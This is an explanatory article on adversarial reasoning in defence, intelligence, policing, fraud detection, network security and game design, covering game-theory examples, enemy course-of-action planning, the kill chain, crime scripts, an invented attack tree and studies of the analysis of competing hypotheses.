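# Adversarial reasoning: how defence, policing, fraud detection, information security and game design model an opponent

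## What adversarial reasoning is and who practises it

Adversarial reasoning is inferring what an intelligent opponent believes, wants and will do next, and choosing one's actions knowing that the opponent is doing the same. Army staffs practise it when they plan against an enemy commander. So do detectives, bank investigators, network defenders, and programmers who write computer opponents for strategy games. Part of the method comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and much of the rest comes from psychology and artificial intelligence.

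*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) defines the subject as "computational approaches to inferring and anticipating an enemy's perceptions, intents and actions". Alexander Kott worked at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and Michael Ownby at the company Solers. Although the paper is dated 2015, it describes as new a military programme that ran from 2004 to 2008, so its view dates from those years. The definition covers only software, but human staffs have always done the same tasks by hand. Kott and Ownby group these tasks under three themes: recognising intentions and plans, discovering deception, and forming a strategy.

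A military staff might learn that enemy lorries are gathering near a northern river crossing. To recognise the plan, it infers from the lorries, and from whatever else it knows, that the enemy probably means to cross there. To discover deception, it asks whether the enemy parked the lorries in plain view to prompt that conclusion. To form a strategy, it places its own reserves where they will still be useful after the enemy has seen them and reacted. The reaction is new evidence about the enemy's plan, so the staff repeats the process. Kott and Ownby list many factors in such reasoning, including the enemy's strengths and objectives, the enemy's picture of one's own side, doctrine and cultural habits, terrain, weather, losses, supplies, and the way each side's moves set off the other's.

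### Opponents and nature

Weather is on that list too, but a staff makes a different kind of guess about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one has falling rocks that will kill the traveller with a probability of 10%, and one has cobras that will do so with a probability of 20%. The traveller can watch the rocks and the snakes for a while, work out these odds and take the safe bridge, because the odds do not change in response to being watched.

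A fugitive must cross a river by either a safe bridge or one exposed to falling rocks, and an armed pursuer on the far bank can guard only one of them. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the pursuer will expect it, so the fugitive should risk the rocks, but the pursuer can work that out too, and so on without end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes outcomes in decision theory as "moves of nature" whose likelihood comes from outside the problem. In game theory, the players have to work out the likelihoods from one another's reasoning.

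A *best response* is the action that does best against a given behaviour of the other side. In the river example, if the pursuer picks a bridge with equal odds, the fugitive's best response is the safe bridge, which gives a two-in-three chance of getting away. But if the fugitive always takes the safe bridge, the pursuer's best response is to wait there every time. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, and no fixed choice of bridge produces one here.

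Chance will. Suppose the pursuer guards the safe bridge with probability *a*, the rocks with probability *b* and the cobras with probability *c*. The fugitive then survives with probability 1 − *a* at the safe bridge, 0.9(1 − *b*) at the rocks and 0.8(1 − *c*) at the cobras. If any of these were higher than the others, the fugitive would go there, so the pursuer does best to make all three equal. Since *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, the answer is about 40%, 34% and 26%. The matching calculation for the fugitive gives 30%, 33% and 37%: the fugitive should take the cobra bridge most often, because the pursuer has least need to guard it. The fugitive who follows these odds survives just under 60% of the time wherever the pursuer stands. (All this assumes that a death from rocks or snakes suits the pursuer as well as a shot.)

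That game is *zero-sum*, which means one side can do better only if the other does worse. In a *non-zero-sum* game the two sides can also gain or lose together. A police negotiator and a hostage-taker want different endings, but both may prefer one in which nobody gets shot. In a two-player zero-sum game, any strategy that gives a player the best possible worst case is also an equilibrium strategy. Most non-zero-sum games have more than one equilibrium, and an analyst cannot predict from the definition of equilibrium alone which one the players will reach.

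### Why game theory is not enough

Kott and Ownby treat game theory as a key element of adversarial reasoning but think it insufficient for practical work. One reason is that problems with an opponent are far harder to compute than problems without one. Until shortly before the two wrote, such problems were unmanageable at any realistic level of detail. Another reason is that battlefield reports arrive late, incomplete and often wrong, sometimes because of enemy deception.

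Kott and Ownby argue that culture, doctrine and psychology often keep an enemy from taking the course of action that would in theory serve it best. A staff that prepares only for the most dangerous plan may therefore miss the most likely one. Kott's own battle-planning tool, CADET, could not represent emotion, misjudgement or deception, which the two counted among its failings. They wanted to use game theory alongside cognitive modelling, machine learning, automated planning and robust control, the engineering of systems that must keep working under hostile disturbance.

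Behavioural game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, partly answers these complaints by modelling how people in experiments depart from the ideal rational player. The complaint about psychology therefore applies mainly to analysis that assumes ideal players on both sides. The complaints about scale and bad information apply however rational the players are.

### The setting after 2001 and the 2006 book

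The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought money to adversarial reasoning. Kott and Ownby link the growing interest in its techniques to the American security posture that followed, and mention DARPA's RAID programme, begun in 2004 to predict enemy moves in city fighting, as one result. They list military planners and intelligence analysts first among the likely users, followed by counter-terrorism, domestic security and law enforcement. They call the people who detect financial fraud and protect information systems "less obvious" users, who also gain from knowing how an opponent thinks while preparing a fraud or an intrusion. Developers of training simulators and commercial games want a cleverer opposing force, and designers of military robots need machines that can reason about whoever is trying to destroy them.

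In July 2006 Kott and William McEneaney published an edited book on the same plan, *Adversarial Reasoning*. Its publisher, Routledge, promises help against threats "from financial cybercrime to asymmetric military conflicts". The early chapters deal with an opponent's intentions and plans, later ones with the mathematics of counter-deception, and the last ones with strategy. The chapter on plan recognition draws its lessons from computer network security. The chapter on detecting deception applies one method to the D-Day landings and the Battle of Midway, and a chapter on imperfect information takes its cases from poker and from Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces. The closing chapter, *Learning from and about the Opponent* (Huang and Sycara, 2006), covers topics including fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the frequencies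 of the other's past moves.

The book covers fraud less than the publisher's description suggests, under one heading in a chapter on deception as a "semantic attack". Thompson and Guillory explain in *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* that the attacker leaves the code and the machines alone and targets the meaning of the information, and so the decisions people base on it. False company accounts fit this description well. No chapter heading in the book mentions police work.

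### Thagard's earlier claim

The idea that these fields share one way of thinking predates the funding. In 1992 the philosopher Paul Thagard published *Adversarial Problem Solving* in the journal *Cognitive Science*. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, military strategy, business and game playing all require a person to build a model of the opponent that includes the opponent's model of the person. Thagard thought people built such models by deduction, analogy, generalising from past cases, and forming and judging explanations of what the opponent had done. His theory of explanatory coherence, on which people accept whichever explanations hang together best, was meant to explain part of this reasoning, particularly where deception was involved.

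*Modeling the Opponent Facilitates Adversarial Problem Solving* (Burns and Vollmeyer, 1998) retells a wartime story in which nested reasoning went wrong. In May 1940 a British trawler was carrying two double agents, code-named Snow and Biscuit, to meet a German boat. Both worked for Britain, but British intelligence had told neither about the other. Biscuit decided from Snow's talk that Snow was a real German agent. Snow decided the same about Biscuit and did everything possible to seem loyal to Germany, which confirmed Biscuit's fears. Biscuit finally locked Snow in a cabin and took the boat home.

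Burns and Vollmeyer then tested Thagard's claim. They had 192 students play a small zero-sum game in pairs. Both players secretly picked one, two or three. If the numbers matched, the "Chooser" won that many points from the "Avoider"; if not, the Avoider won one point. After 25 rounds, the students played a second game of 30. Some pairs played each other again, while the others unknowingly played against a fixed sequence of numbers. In every pair, the experimenters told one player that the opponent was the same and the other that it was someone new, so only one of them could use the right model.

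When the pair met again, Avoiders who knew it improved on their first-game result by an average of 3.25 points, while those who expected a stranger did 2.75 points worse. Against the fixed sequence the pattern reversed, as expected. The effect is statistically significant but small compared with the spread of individual scores, which was around ten points. In the researchers' earlier studies of the same game, players who knew better than their rival what the other player thought of them tended to win (correlations of 0.29 and 0.37). Knowing better what the other player was like made no difference. Their measure of that knowledge was crude, based on ratings on scales such as cruel to kind, but the result agrees with Thagard's emphasis on the opponent's model of oneself.

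### Five fields at work

A battalion staff, the officers who plan for a commander with several hundred soldiers, has to judge by evening whether the enemy will hold a village or withdraw overnight. A police unit looking at a run of burglaries asks where the crew will strike next, and whether extra patrols will stop it or only move it across town. A bank's fraud analyst sees that a card used for years to buy groceries in one city has bought three telephones at midnight, and has to judge whether a thief is using it or the holder is shopping for the family. A network defender sees an employee's account log in at three in the morning and begin copying files. A designer of computer opponents has to write a program that guesses from a human player's moves where the player will attack. *Knowledgeable Opponent Models for Enemy Submarine Tactics in Training Simulators* (1979) is an early report on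 software that would learn to play the enemy submarine by watching how instructors played it.

| Case | Opponent | What the defender observes | Speed of decisions | How often the truth comes out | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion staff | Enemy commander and troops | Scattered sightings from sensors and patrols; most of the enemy is out of sight | Minutes in a fight, hours or days in planning | Often, at least in part, after the fight | Lives, ground, harm to civilians |
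| Police unit | Offenders, often unidentified | Crime reports, witnesses, cameras | Days to weeks | Only for the cases it solves | More victims, or an innocent person under arrest |
| Bank fraud desk | Thief, or a dishonest customer | A stream of payments and log-ins | Seconds for a card payment | Often for payments it allows, seldom for those it refuses | Lost money, or an honest customer turned away |
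| Network defender | Intruder, often anonymous | Huge logs and automatic alerts | Seconds in an attack, months in an investigation | Late, and sometimes never | Stolen data, halted services |
| Designer of computer opponents | Human player | Every move the game's rules let the program see | Fractions of a second to minutes | Nearly always, since the game keeps a full record | A dull game, or a trainee who learns the wrong lesson |

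The rows for the battalion and the network defender draw on a comparison in *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015). In military usage, "kinetic" refers to physical combat. The other three rows outline ordinary practice.

### One discipline or several trades

The first argument for treating the five jobs as a single discipline is that they involve the same tasks. In each, somebody has to infer an opponent's plan, consider whether the signs are genuine and choose a move that will still work after the opponent responds. The mathematics of the three bridges is the same whether lives or telephones are at stake. Researchers from different fields also meet, as at AAAI's symposium *Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines*, whose programme included both a fraud-detection agent and formal theories of deception.

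People also seem to make similar mistakes in different fields. In a series of DARPA battle simulations that Kott and colleagues describe, commanders interpreted the information they had correctly only about 60% of the time, often because they held on to an earlier belief. Network defenders, too, tend to ignore evidence against what they already think, but Kott and colleagues consider the research on network defence too thin to show whether the same mental mechanisms are at work.

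Evidence from accounting supports both camps. In *Detecting Deception*, Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001) gave 24 auditors four cases of manipulated company accounts. Many auditors missed the manipulations, and a few caught them consistently. Fraud is so rare in any one auditor's work that the successful few could hardly have learned the skill on the job, and Johnson and colleagues trace it to experience of deception in everyday life. When these auditors noticed an inconsistency, they asked what the managers might want and what they could have done to get it. This is the general skill Thagard describes. The failures came from gaps in knowledge of accounting. A computer model that included each auditor's gaps accounted for 84 of the 96 results. Johnson and colleagues had derived the gaps from the errors they were explaining, so the fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, but it is hard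 to see how anyone could spot false accounts without knowing what honest ones look like.

In *Adversarial Thinking and Wargames*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, security specialist Adam Shostack argues that military and corporate security are separate trades. He sees three differences between military cadets and a company's security staff. A company has no forces with which to break an attacker's will and wants mainly to get on with its business. Cadets also spend years learning to see the world in terms of fights, and they chose military life and were selected for it by the academies. Kott and colleagues list differences between the conflicts themselves. Military doctrine holds that the defender has the advantage in physical battle, but on networks the attacker has it. Deceiving an army takes planning and resources, while one person can carry out a deception on a network with few resources.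 Network defenders also have no agreed equivalent of the map that soldiers share.

Much then depends on whether skill against one kind of opponent carries over to another, and experiments have given conflicting results. In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers play an abstract laboratory game with the same structure as one they face on the pitch, and the players came very close to equilibrium. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2019) gave professionals a task logically identical to one they were good at but without the familiar cues, and the professionals did far worse. Neither experiment tested a move between two of the five fields, such as a detective joining a bank's fraud desk, which would change both the cues and the subject matter.

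## Describing the opponent's goals, means and costs

An *opponent model* is a description of an opponent, in words or software, used to predict what the opponent will do. A first draft usually covers the opponent's goals, means and limits, what it can see of the defender, and the costs of each possible action. A detective might write that a burglary crew wants jewellery and cash and has a van and someone who can force a patio door. The crew works only on weekday mornings, because one member has an evening job. It can see which drives are empty but not which houses have alarms, and a house with a dog would take more time and carry more risk than the house next door. Any of these guesses may be wrong, but writing them down lets colleagues check them.

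### Enemy courses of action

Armies have the most formal procedure for describing an opponent. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019) describes four steps. The staff marks out the area that matters, works out how terrain, weather and civilians will affect both sides, describes the enemy's equipment and usual methods, and lists the enemy's *courses of action*, the plans open to the enemy commander.

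In that last step, the staff starts from the enemy's objective and the conditions the enemy would count as success, then works out what jobs the enemy has to get done. Part of the enemy force does the main job while other parts help, for instance by pinning down reserves or watching for approaching troops. Next, the staff asks who could do each job. An infantry platoon with thermal sensors may keep watch on one battlefield and a civilian with a mobile phone at a third-floor window on another, so a staff that looked only for the platoon would miss the civilian. The staff tests each enemy plan for feasibility and completeness as it would test its own, ranks the plans from most to least likely, and marks the one most dangerous to its own side, which is sometimes also the most likely.

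The Army illustrates this with Ernest Swinton's *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, a training story from the Boer War. An inexperienced British lieutenant with 50 soldiers has to hold a river crossing. A Boer intelligence officer thinks the lieutenant will most likely leave the crossing undefended until the next day or dig in just beyond it. The lieutenant is less likely to occupy the village that overlooks the crossing, and least likely to take a position in the riverbed, which goes against British doctrine. But the British could do the Boers the most harm from the riverbed, so the officer keeps it on the list and asks for scouts to check both it and the village.

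A commander then approves a plan built to beat the enemy's most likely course of action, with options in case the enemy does something else. In *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield and Predictive Intelligence* (1987), Major Russell Thaden described a strong expectation in the Army that this process would predict enemy action. The U.S. Army still asks staffs to rank the enemy's possible courses of action, but now tells them that they cannot predict which one the enemy will choose.

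Planning for the worst case can lead to more casualties on average than planning for the likely one. Suppose a battalion has to take a village, and its staff thinks there is a 90% chance that the enemy will stay put and a 10% chance that it will counterattack at night. One plan sends most of the battalion into the village and keeps a reserve. The battalion would take 30 casualties if the enemy stays put and 50 if it counterattacks. The other plan holds nearly everyone back to meet a counterattack, which weakens the assault. The battalion would take 60 casualties if the enemy stays put and 20 if it counterattacks. The first plan averages 32 casualties and the second 56, and the second has the lower average only if the chance of a counterattack is above 50%. A counterattack is much less likely than that if the enemy has never attacked at night, its doctrine discourages it, or its commander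 tends to hesitate. But if a single bad night would destroy the battalion, its commander could reasonably choose the plan with the higher average.

### Attacks and crimes as sequences of steps

Network defenders and police often do not know who the opponent is, so they describe the opponent's method instead. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven phases, called the *kill chain*. The intruder researches the target, hides malicious code in an ordinary-looking file, delivers the file (often by email), triggers the code, installs a permanent way back in, opens a channel for giving the machine orders, and only then steals or damages anything. The intruder needs all seven phases, so a defender who blocks one stops that attempt.

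Persistent intruders try again, but they reuse tools and servers because making new ones every time would cost too much. Hutchins and colleagues describe three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered that the intruders were using a previously unknown software flaw. In March the intruders changed their packaging and delivery enough to get past the defences at those phases, but they used the same flaw again, and at least one block still held. By June the defenders could detect or stop them at most phases. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such intruders have no inherent advantage, whereas Kott and colleagues thought that attackers on networks do have one. The kill chain supports the more hopeful view only as long as intruders keep reusing something, and three attempts that one company chose as an illustration cannot show how often they do.

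MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, keeps a much larger catalogue called ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as based on real-world observations. A *tactic* in ATT&CK is something the intruder wants to achieve at a given moment, such as stealing passwords, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released on 13 October 2026, lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 178 groups of intruders for company networks alone. The same release added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE also revises the categories, and in April it split the tactic of evading defences into staying hidden and disabling the defences. A hospital's security team can look up groups that have attacked hospitals and check which of their techniques it would notice, but the catalogue doesn't include methods that have not yet been observed.

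In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Derek Cornish, a criminologist at the London School of Economics, borrowed the notion of a *script* from cognitive science. A script is the sequence of actions that people know by heart for a familiar situation. In a restaurant, for example, they wait for a seat, order, eat, pay and leave. A *crime script* sets out the actions in an offence, from preparation to aftermath. Cornish was interested in *situational prevention*, which makes an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to reform the offender or even identify them.

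The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35* sets out a simplified version of Cornish's script for joyriding, with a response for each stage. Joyriders need tools, so the authorities can control the sale of duplicate keys. They have to enter a car park and loiter there, so the owner can put up barriers and cameras. Afterwards they often abandon the car on waste ground, which police can watch. Watching waste ground would not work against a gang that exports stolen cars. Cornish therefore insisted on identifying the motive correctly and warned against generalising too early from one kind of theft to another.

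Fraud researchers have also adopted crime scripts. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) combines 50 studies of online romance scams into a script of nine scenes, from the fake profile through a long courtship to the first request for money, and sometimes to blackmail or a second fraud on the same victim. It found that scammers often go back and repeat a scene, depending on how the victim responds, whereas most of the ten earlier models it compared assumed a fixed order. A bank therefore cannot assume that a customer who refused to pay once is out of danger. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, a review of scripts for several kinds of internet fraud, found three elements in all of them: talking to the victim, recruiting helpers, and using money mules, who pass stolen money through their own accounts. Closing mule accounts could therefore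 hinder several kinds of fraud at once.

Weak evidence suggests that situational prevention reduces fraud. Prenzler (2020) reviewed 19 counter-fraud projects and recommended the situational approach, although there was only some evidence of a likely benefit for 17 of them. Most evaluations compared one group before and after the change, often over a year or less, so something else could have caused the improvement.

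### Rules and goals for computer opponents

A programmer who writes a computer opponent has to describe it precisely enough for a machine to act on. The simplest way is to write behaviour rules, such as having a guard investigate any noise it hears and retreat when wounded. Players soon learn such rules and exploit them. The programmer can instead give the guard a goal and a list of actions, each with a numerical cost, and let the program search for the sequence that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. This guard can reach its goal in a way the programmer never thought of.

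Kott's battle-planning tool CADET used rules to predict what the enemy would do. If a plan moved one friendly unit through another's lines within range of enemy artillery, one rule added a bombardment to the expected events and another added a reply to it. CADET never compared alternative enemy moves. Kott and Ownby nevertheless report that nine officers, who did not know which plans came from a computer, gave CADET's plans an average of 4.2 out of 10 and those of human staffs 4.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The officers never felt that CADET's plans took too little account of the enemy. Kott and Ownby call the program's apparent foresight "largely an illusion", because it worked backwards from key events that a person had already chosen. The officers graded the plans on paper, so the test could not show whether a real enemy would have reacted as the rules predicted.

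### An attack tree with costs

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) showed how to diagram an attacker's costs. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. The attacker's cost is the price of the cheapest branch if any one will do, or the total if all are needed. In the invented example below, a thief wants a silver cup from a small-town museum, and each price includes an allowance for the risk of prison.

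- Take the cup (any one of the four routes): £3,000
  - Steal it during opening hours (both steps): £3,000
    - Distract the attendant: £500
    - Get a copy of the key to the display case: £2,500
  - Rob the van that takes it to be polished (both steps): £3,800
    - Find out the date: £300
    - Stop the van: £3,500
  - Have someone inside carry it out (either will do): £4,500
    - Plant an accomplice among the volunteers: £4,500
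    - Bribe the cleaner: £6,000
  - Break in at night (both steps): £5,000
    - Get past the alarm: £4,000
    - Smash the case: £1,000

The thief's cheapest route is a daytime theft with a copied key, which costs £3,000. If the museum fits a better lock and a copied key now costs £6,000, the daytime theft rises to £6,500, so the thief will rob the van instead for £3,800. The lock therefore adds £3,500 to the cost of the daytime theft but only £800 to the cost of stealing the cup. If the museum also starts keeping the polishing dates secret, so that finding one out costs £2,000, robbing the van rises to £5,500 and the thief's cheapest option becomes planting a volunteer, at £4,500.

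Whether the thief goes that far depends on how much he or she values the cup. Someone who could sell it for £4,000 would now give up, but a collector who has wanted this particular cup for years would not. Schneier stresses that a tree is useful only together with facts about the attacker, including skill, money and willingness to take risks. A thief who will not threaten a driver, for example, cannot use the van route. The defender can also leave out a branch, so Schneier advises giving the tree to somebody else and repeating this over months if necessary. Intuition about the easiest attack can be badly wrong. In Schneier's example of a popular email encryption program, people worried about the length of the encryption key, although a spy could far more easily record what the victim typed.

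### Capability and intention

The museum could research most of the prices in that tree, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether any thief wanted the cup. Military staffs have the same difficulty. They can photograph launchers, count them and look up their range. In one example in the U.S. Army manual, an enemy brigade has artillery that reaches 37 kilometres and a reserve that can interfere with an airborne landing in 15 to 45 minutes. Capabilities like these usually take months or years to change, but an intention can change overnight. Only a few people may know it, and the opponent has every reason to hide it.

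Some analysts therefore leave intention out. *Modeling Adversaries* (Reinhardt, 2016), a survey of methods for judging defences against nuclear smuggling, says that in the most common risk calculation, analysts assume an attack and consider only whether the defences would catch it. This ignores deterrence and attackers who switch to another route, as the thief did. The other methods all have weaknesses too. Analysts can ask experts for probabilities, but the experts may be biased. They can use historical cases if they assume that adversaries do not adapt. Or they can model the adversary's choice, which means guessing at the adversary's preferences.

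Reinhardt also shows that a rough estimate of intention is sometimes enough. In one example, a defender chooses between patrols and detectors, and the attacker sees the choice before coming by sea or by land. The experts could double or triple their estimate for one of the attacks without changing which defence was better. Likewise, the battalion staff could raise their estimate of the chance of a counterattack from 10% to 30% and still choose the first plan.

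In practice analysts often judge intention from capability, and this can mislead them. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, describes such a case in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. In October 1973 CIA analysts knew that Egypt and Syria had mobilised. They thought that Egypt would not start a war it was bound to lose, and that it needed several more years to rebuild its air force. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, planned to use Soviet missiles against Israel's aircraft instead, and Sadat's government had encouraged the belief about the air force. The analysts had judged the Egyptian air force correctly and still misunderstood what Sadat thought was enough to go to war. (Investigators of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 have also had to ask why Israel misjudged an enemy it watched closely.)

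### Mirror imaging

*Mirror imaging* is assuming that an opponent sees the world and values outcomes the way the analyst does. It is hard to avoid because evidence about an opponent always has gaps, and analysts tend to fill them with whatever seems reasonable to them. Davis points out that specialists do it too. The CIA's experts on the Soviet Union had studied its leaders for years and resented being accused of mirror imaging. Their knowledge was usually good enough, but when it wasn't, they relied on what would make sense to someone with an American education.

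American intelligence gave no warning before India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had just come to power, had been open about its nuclear aims. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, found that analysts and policymakers had expected the party to drop its campaign promise once it faced the realities of office, as a Western party might. They also could not see why any government would give up economic benefits to carry out a test. But the BJP meant what it had said, and was in a hurry because its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

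The failure had causes besides mirror imaging. American diplomats had confronted India with evidence of test preparations in 1995, which helped Indian officials learn what to hide. Few people in India knew about the plan, and the CIA had one analyst regularly assigned to the subject. Jeremiah thought American failure and Indian secrecy were about equally responsible. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* also attributes the failure to intelligence analysts and policy officials throughout the government.

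Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts, including people who had lived in the country, whenever something important changed there, such as the party in power. He also wanted somebody to argue for a different conclusion from the same evidence. Davis recommended a more formal version of this, called *challenge analysis*, in which analysts work through alternative explanations before settling on one. The U.S. Army tells its analysts to look at the situation from the enemy commander's position. When the enemy is a guerrilla group, it suggests that they may have to give up words such as "commander" and "mission", which can bring in assumptions from their own army. Some organisations also have people play the opponent.

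It is much less certain how well any of this works. Davis thought that no amount of warning about mirror imaging could prevent it, and cited a comparison with optical illusions, which people still see after someone has explained them. Research in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* also challenges the idea that greater expertise is the answer to intelligence failures. After the fall of the Berlin Wall, which CIA experts had not expected so soon, one senior analyst remarked that the deeper the analysts' expertise, the longer they had taken to see what was happening. If that is right, Jeremiah's outside experts would be useful mainly because they make different assumptions.

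Challenge analysis has a mixed record even in the Indian case. Some CIA analysts said they had considered the contrary view before the tests but had reached the same answer as in earlier years. Davis bases his support for the technique on long experience and on case histories that analysts presented in a CIA course on successes and failures. Such cases cannot show how often analysts used the technique and were still wrong, or how often they were right without it. Davis accepted that anecdotes could not replace controlled experiments on analysts. Burns and Vollmeyer's number game suggests that a more accurate picture of the opponent is useful, but it does not show how an intelligence agency could get one.

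## Inferring intentions and plans from actions

A defender can infer what opponents intend by watching what they do. The military staff in the earlier example saw lorries gathering near a northern river crossing and inferred that the enemy meant to cross there. How far the staff should trust that inference depends on how likely a northern crossing was before the lorries appeared, and on how much more often lorries would gather there before a northern crossing than before a southern one.

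*Bayes' rule* combines the two. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is. Suppose the staff had put the chance of a northern crossing at 30% and of a southern one at 70%. The staff would expect lorries in the north 80% of the time before a northern crossing and 20% of the time before a southern one, because the north has a good road. Seeing lorries there therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which changes the odds from 3:7 to 12:7 and raises the probability of a northern crossing to 63%. Scouts then look for bridging equipment in the north, which they would find 60% of the time before a northern crossing and 5% of the time before a southern one. If they find some, the ratio is 12 and the probability rises to 95%. If they find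 none, the ratio is 40% divided by 95%, and the probability falls to 42%.

Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help choose between them, however dramatic it is. If the enemy shells the whole front before any crossing, the shelling shows that a crossing is coming but not where. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the former CIA analyst Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but helps little in telling one illness from another. Analysts often find that most of the evidence for their favourite explanation would also have turned up if another explanation were true.

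### Heuer's matrix

Heuer thought most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it and stop when they have enough. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, or ACH, is an eight-step procedure meant to make them compare several answers at once. Heuer illustrates it with the question of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence service's headquarters in 1993. The evidence in the example is invented.

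1. Analysts with different backgrounds list all the hypotheses they can think of, such as no retaliation, minor terrorist acts or a major attack. They drop a hypothesis only when evidence counts against it. A lack of evidence for it is not enough, especially if the hypothesis is that the opponent is deceiving them.
2. They list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see under some hypothesis but haven't seen.
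3. They draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Taking one row at a time, they mark whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis. Saddam Hussein's public statement fits all three, since he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents fit retaliation better.
4. They delete the rows that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reword the hypotheses if necessary.
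5. They go down each column and look at the evidence *against* that hypothesis. The one with the least against it is probably the likeliest.
6. They ask how the conclusion would change if a few decisive items were wrong, or if the opponent had planted them. In the Iraqi example, the conclusion depends heavily on an assumption that Saddam could not afford the loss of face.
7. They report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones they think are wrong.
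8. They list future events that would show that things were taking a different course.

The third step expresses the likelihood ratio in words. Heuer suggests that analysts could fill each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The fifth step departs from Bayes' rule because it leaves out how likely each hypothesis was to begin with and gives little weight to supporting evidence. Heuer reasoned that any amount of consistent evidence may also fit some other hypothesis, while one inconsistent item can be enough to reject a hypothesis. This is sound when the evidence flatly contradicts a hypothesis. Evidence about an opponent is more often just somewhat unlikely under one hypothesis and less unlikely under another, and then counting minus signs loses information. Heuer called the count a rough ranking and told analysts not to let the matrix decide for them.

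### Tests of the method

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, had a half-day course in ACH and used it on the task. The rest worked as they liked. They all had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), twelve facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and the percentage of each tribe that had each characteristic. By Bayes' rule, he most probably belonged to the Conda tribe (46%), followed by the Dengo (31%). Nine of the 25 ACH users chose Conda, and so did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in each group.

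The answer to this puzzle depends on the population shares. On the twelve facts alone, the man is slightly more likely to be Acanda than Conda, by 36% to 33%, but only one person in twenty is Acanda. Three of the 25 ACH users took the shares into account, compared with 13 of the others. Heuer's count of inconsistent facts does not help much. If an analyst marks a fact as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half of its members match the man on it, the Acanda, Bango and Conda each have five inconsistent facts and the Dengo have seven. Twenty of the ACH users gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with three of the 16 others who ranked all four.

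The training did change how the analysts worked. ACH users were more likely to list all twelve facts (92% against 68%), to consider which facts were most useful (80% against 32%) and to check whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed (60% against 4%). But only five of them followed the method's rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, so the experiment tested a short course in ACH more than ACH itself. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed probability estimates from the same experiment. The ACH users' estimates were less coherent (they broke the rules of probability more often) and marginally less accurate.

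Real intelligence seldom comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence about whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. In each of six cases, participants saw a background check with a verdict such as "likely" and the claims of two informants, whom the police had graded for reliability. Participants had already stated what probability they attached to each word and grade, and the researchers calculated what each person's own numbers implied. For instance, a participant might take the background check to mean a 75% chance that the suspect was an artist. If an informant whom the participant thinks is right 55% of the time agrees, the chance rises to 79%. If the other informant, whom the participant thinks is right 95% of the time, then says that the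 suspect is a gang member, the chance falls to 16%.

Both groups moved much too little from 50-50. The answers implied by their own numbers were on average 33 percentage points away from it, but their actual answers, adjusted to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away. ACH users did no better than the others on any measure. The six cases formed three pairs, with the same evidence pointing in opposite directions within each pair. ACH users' answers to the two cases in a pair differed by 22 points on average, compared with 18 for the others, a gap of borderline statistical significance. When ACH users considered a piece of evidence no better than a coin toss, they still gave it about a third of the weight of perfectly reliable evidence, although the third and fourth steps are meant to remove such evidence. The participants were not analysts and had only brief instructions, so the study is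 better evidence of how the method works for novices than of how it works in an agency.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, Product on Purpose's critical guide to the method, describes a 2025 experiment by Otzipka in which ACH made people more confident in their judgements of guilt without making them more accurate or less biased. It also describes a 2024 experiment by Dhami and colleagues in which Heuer's matrix layout did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but swapping the rows and columns did.

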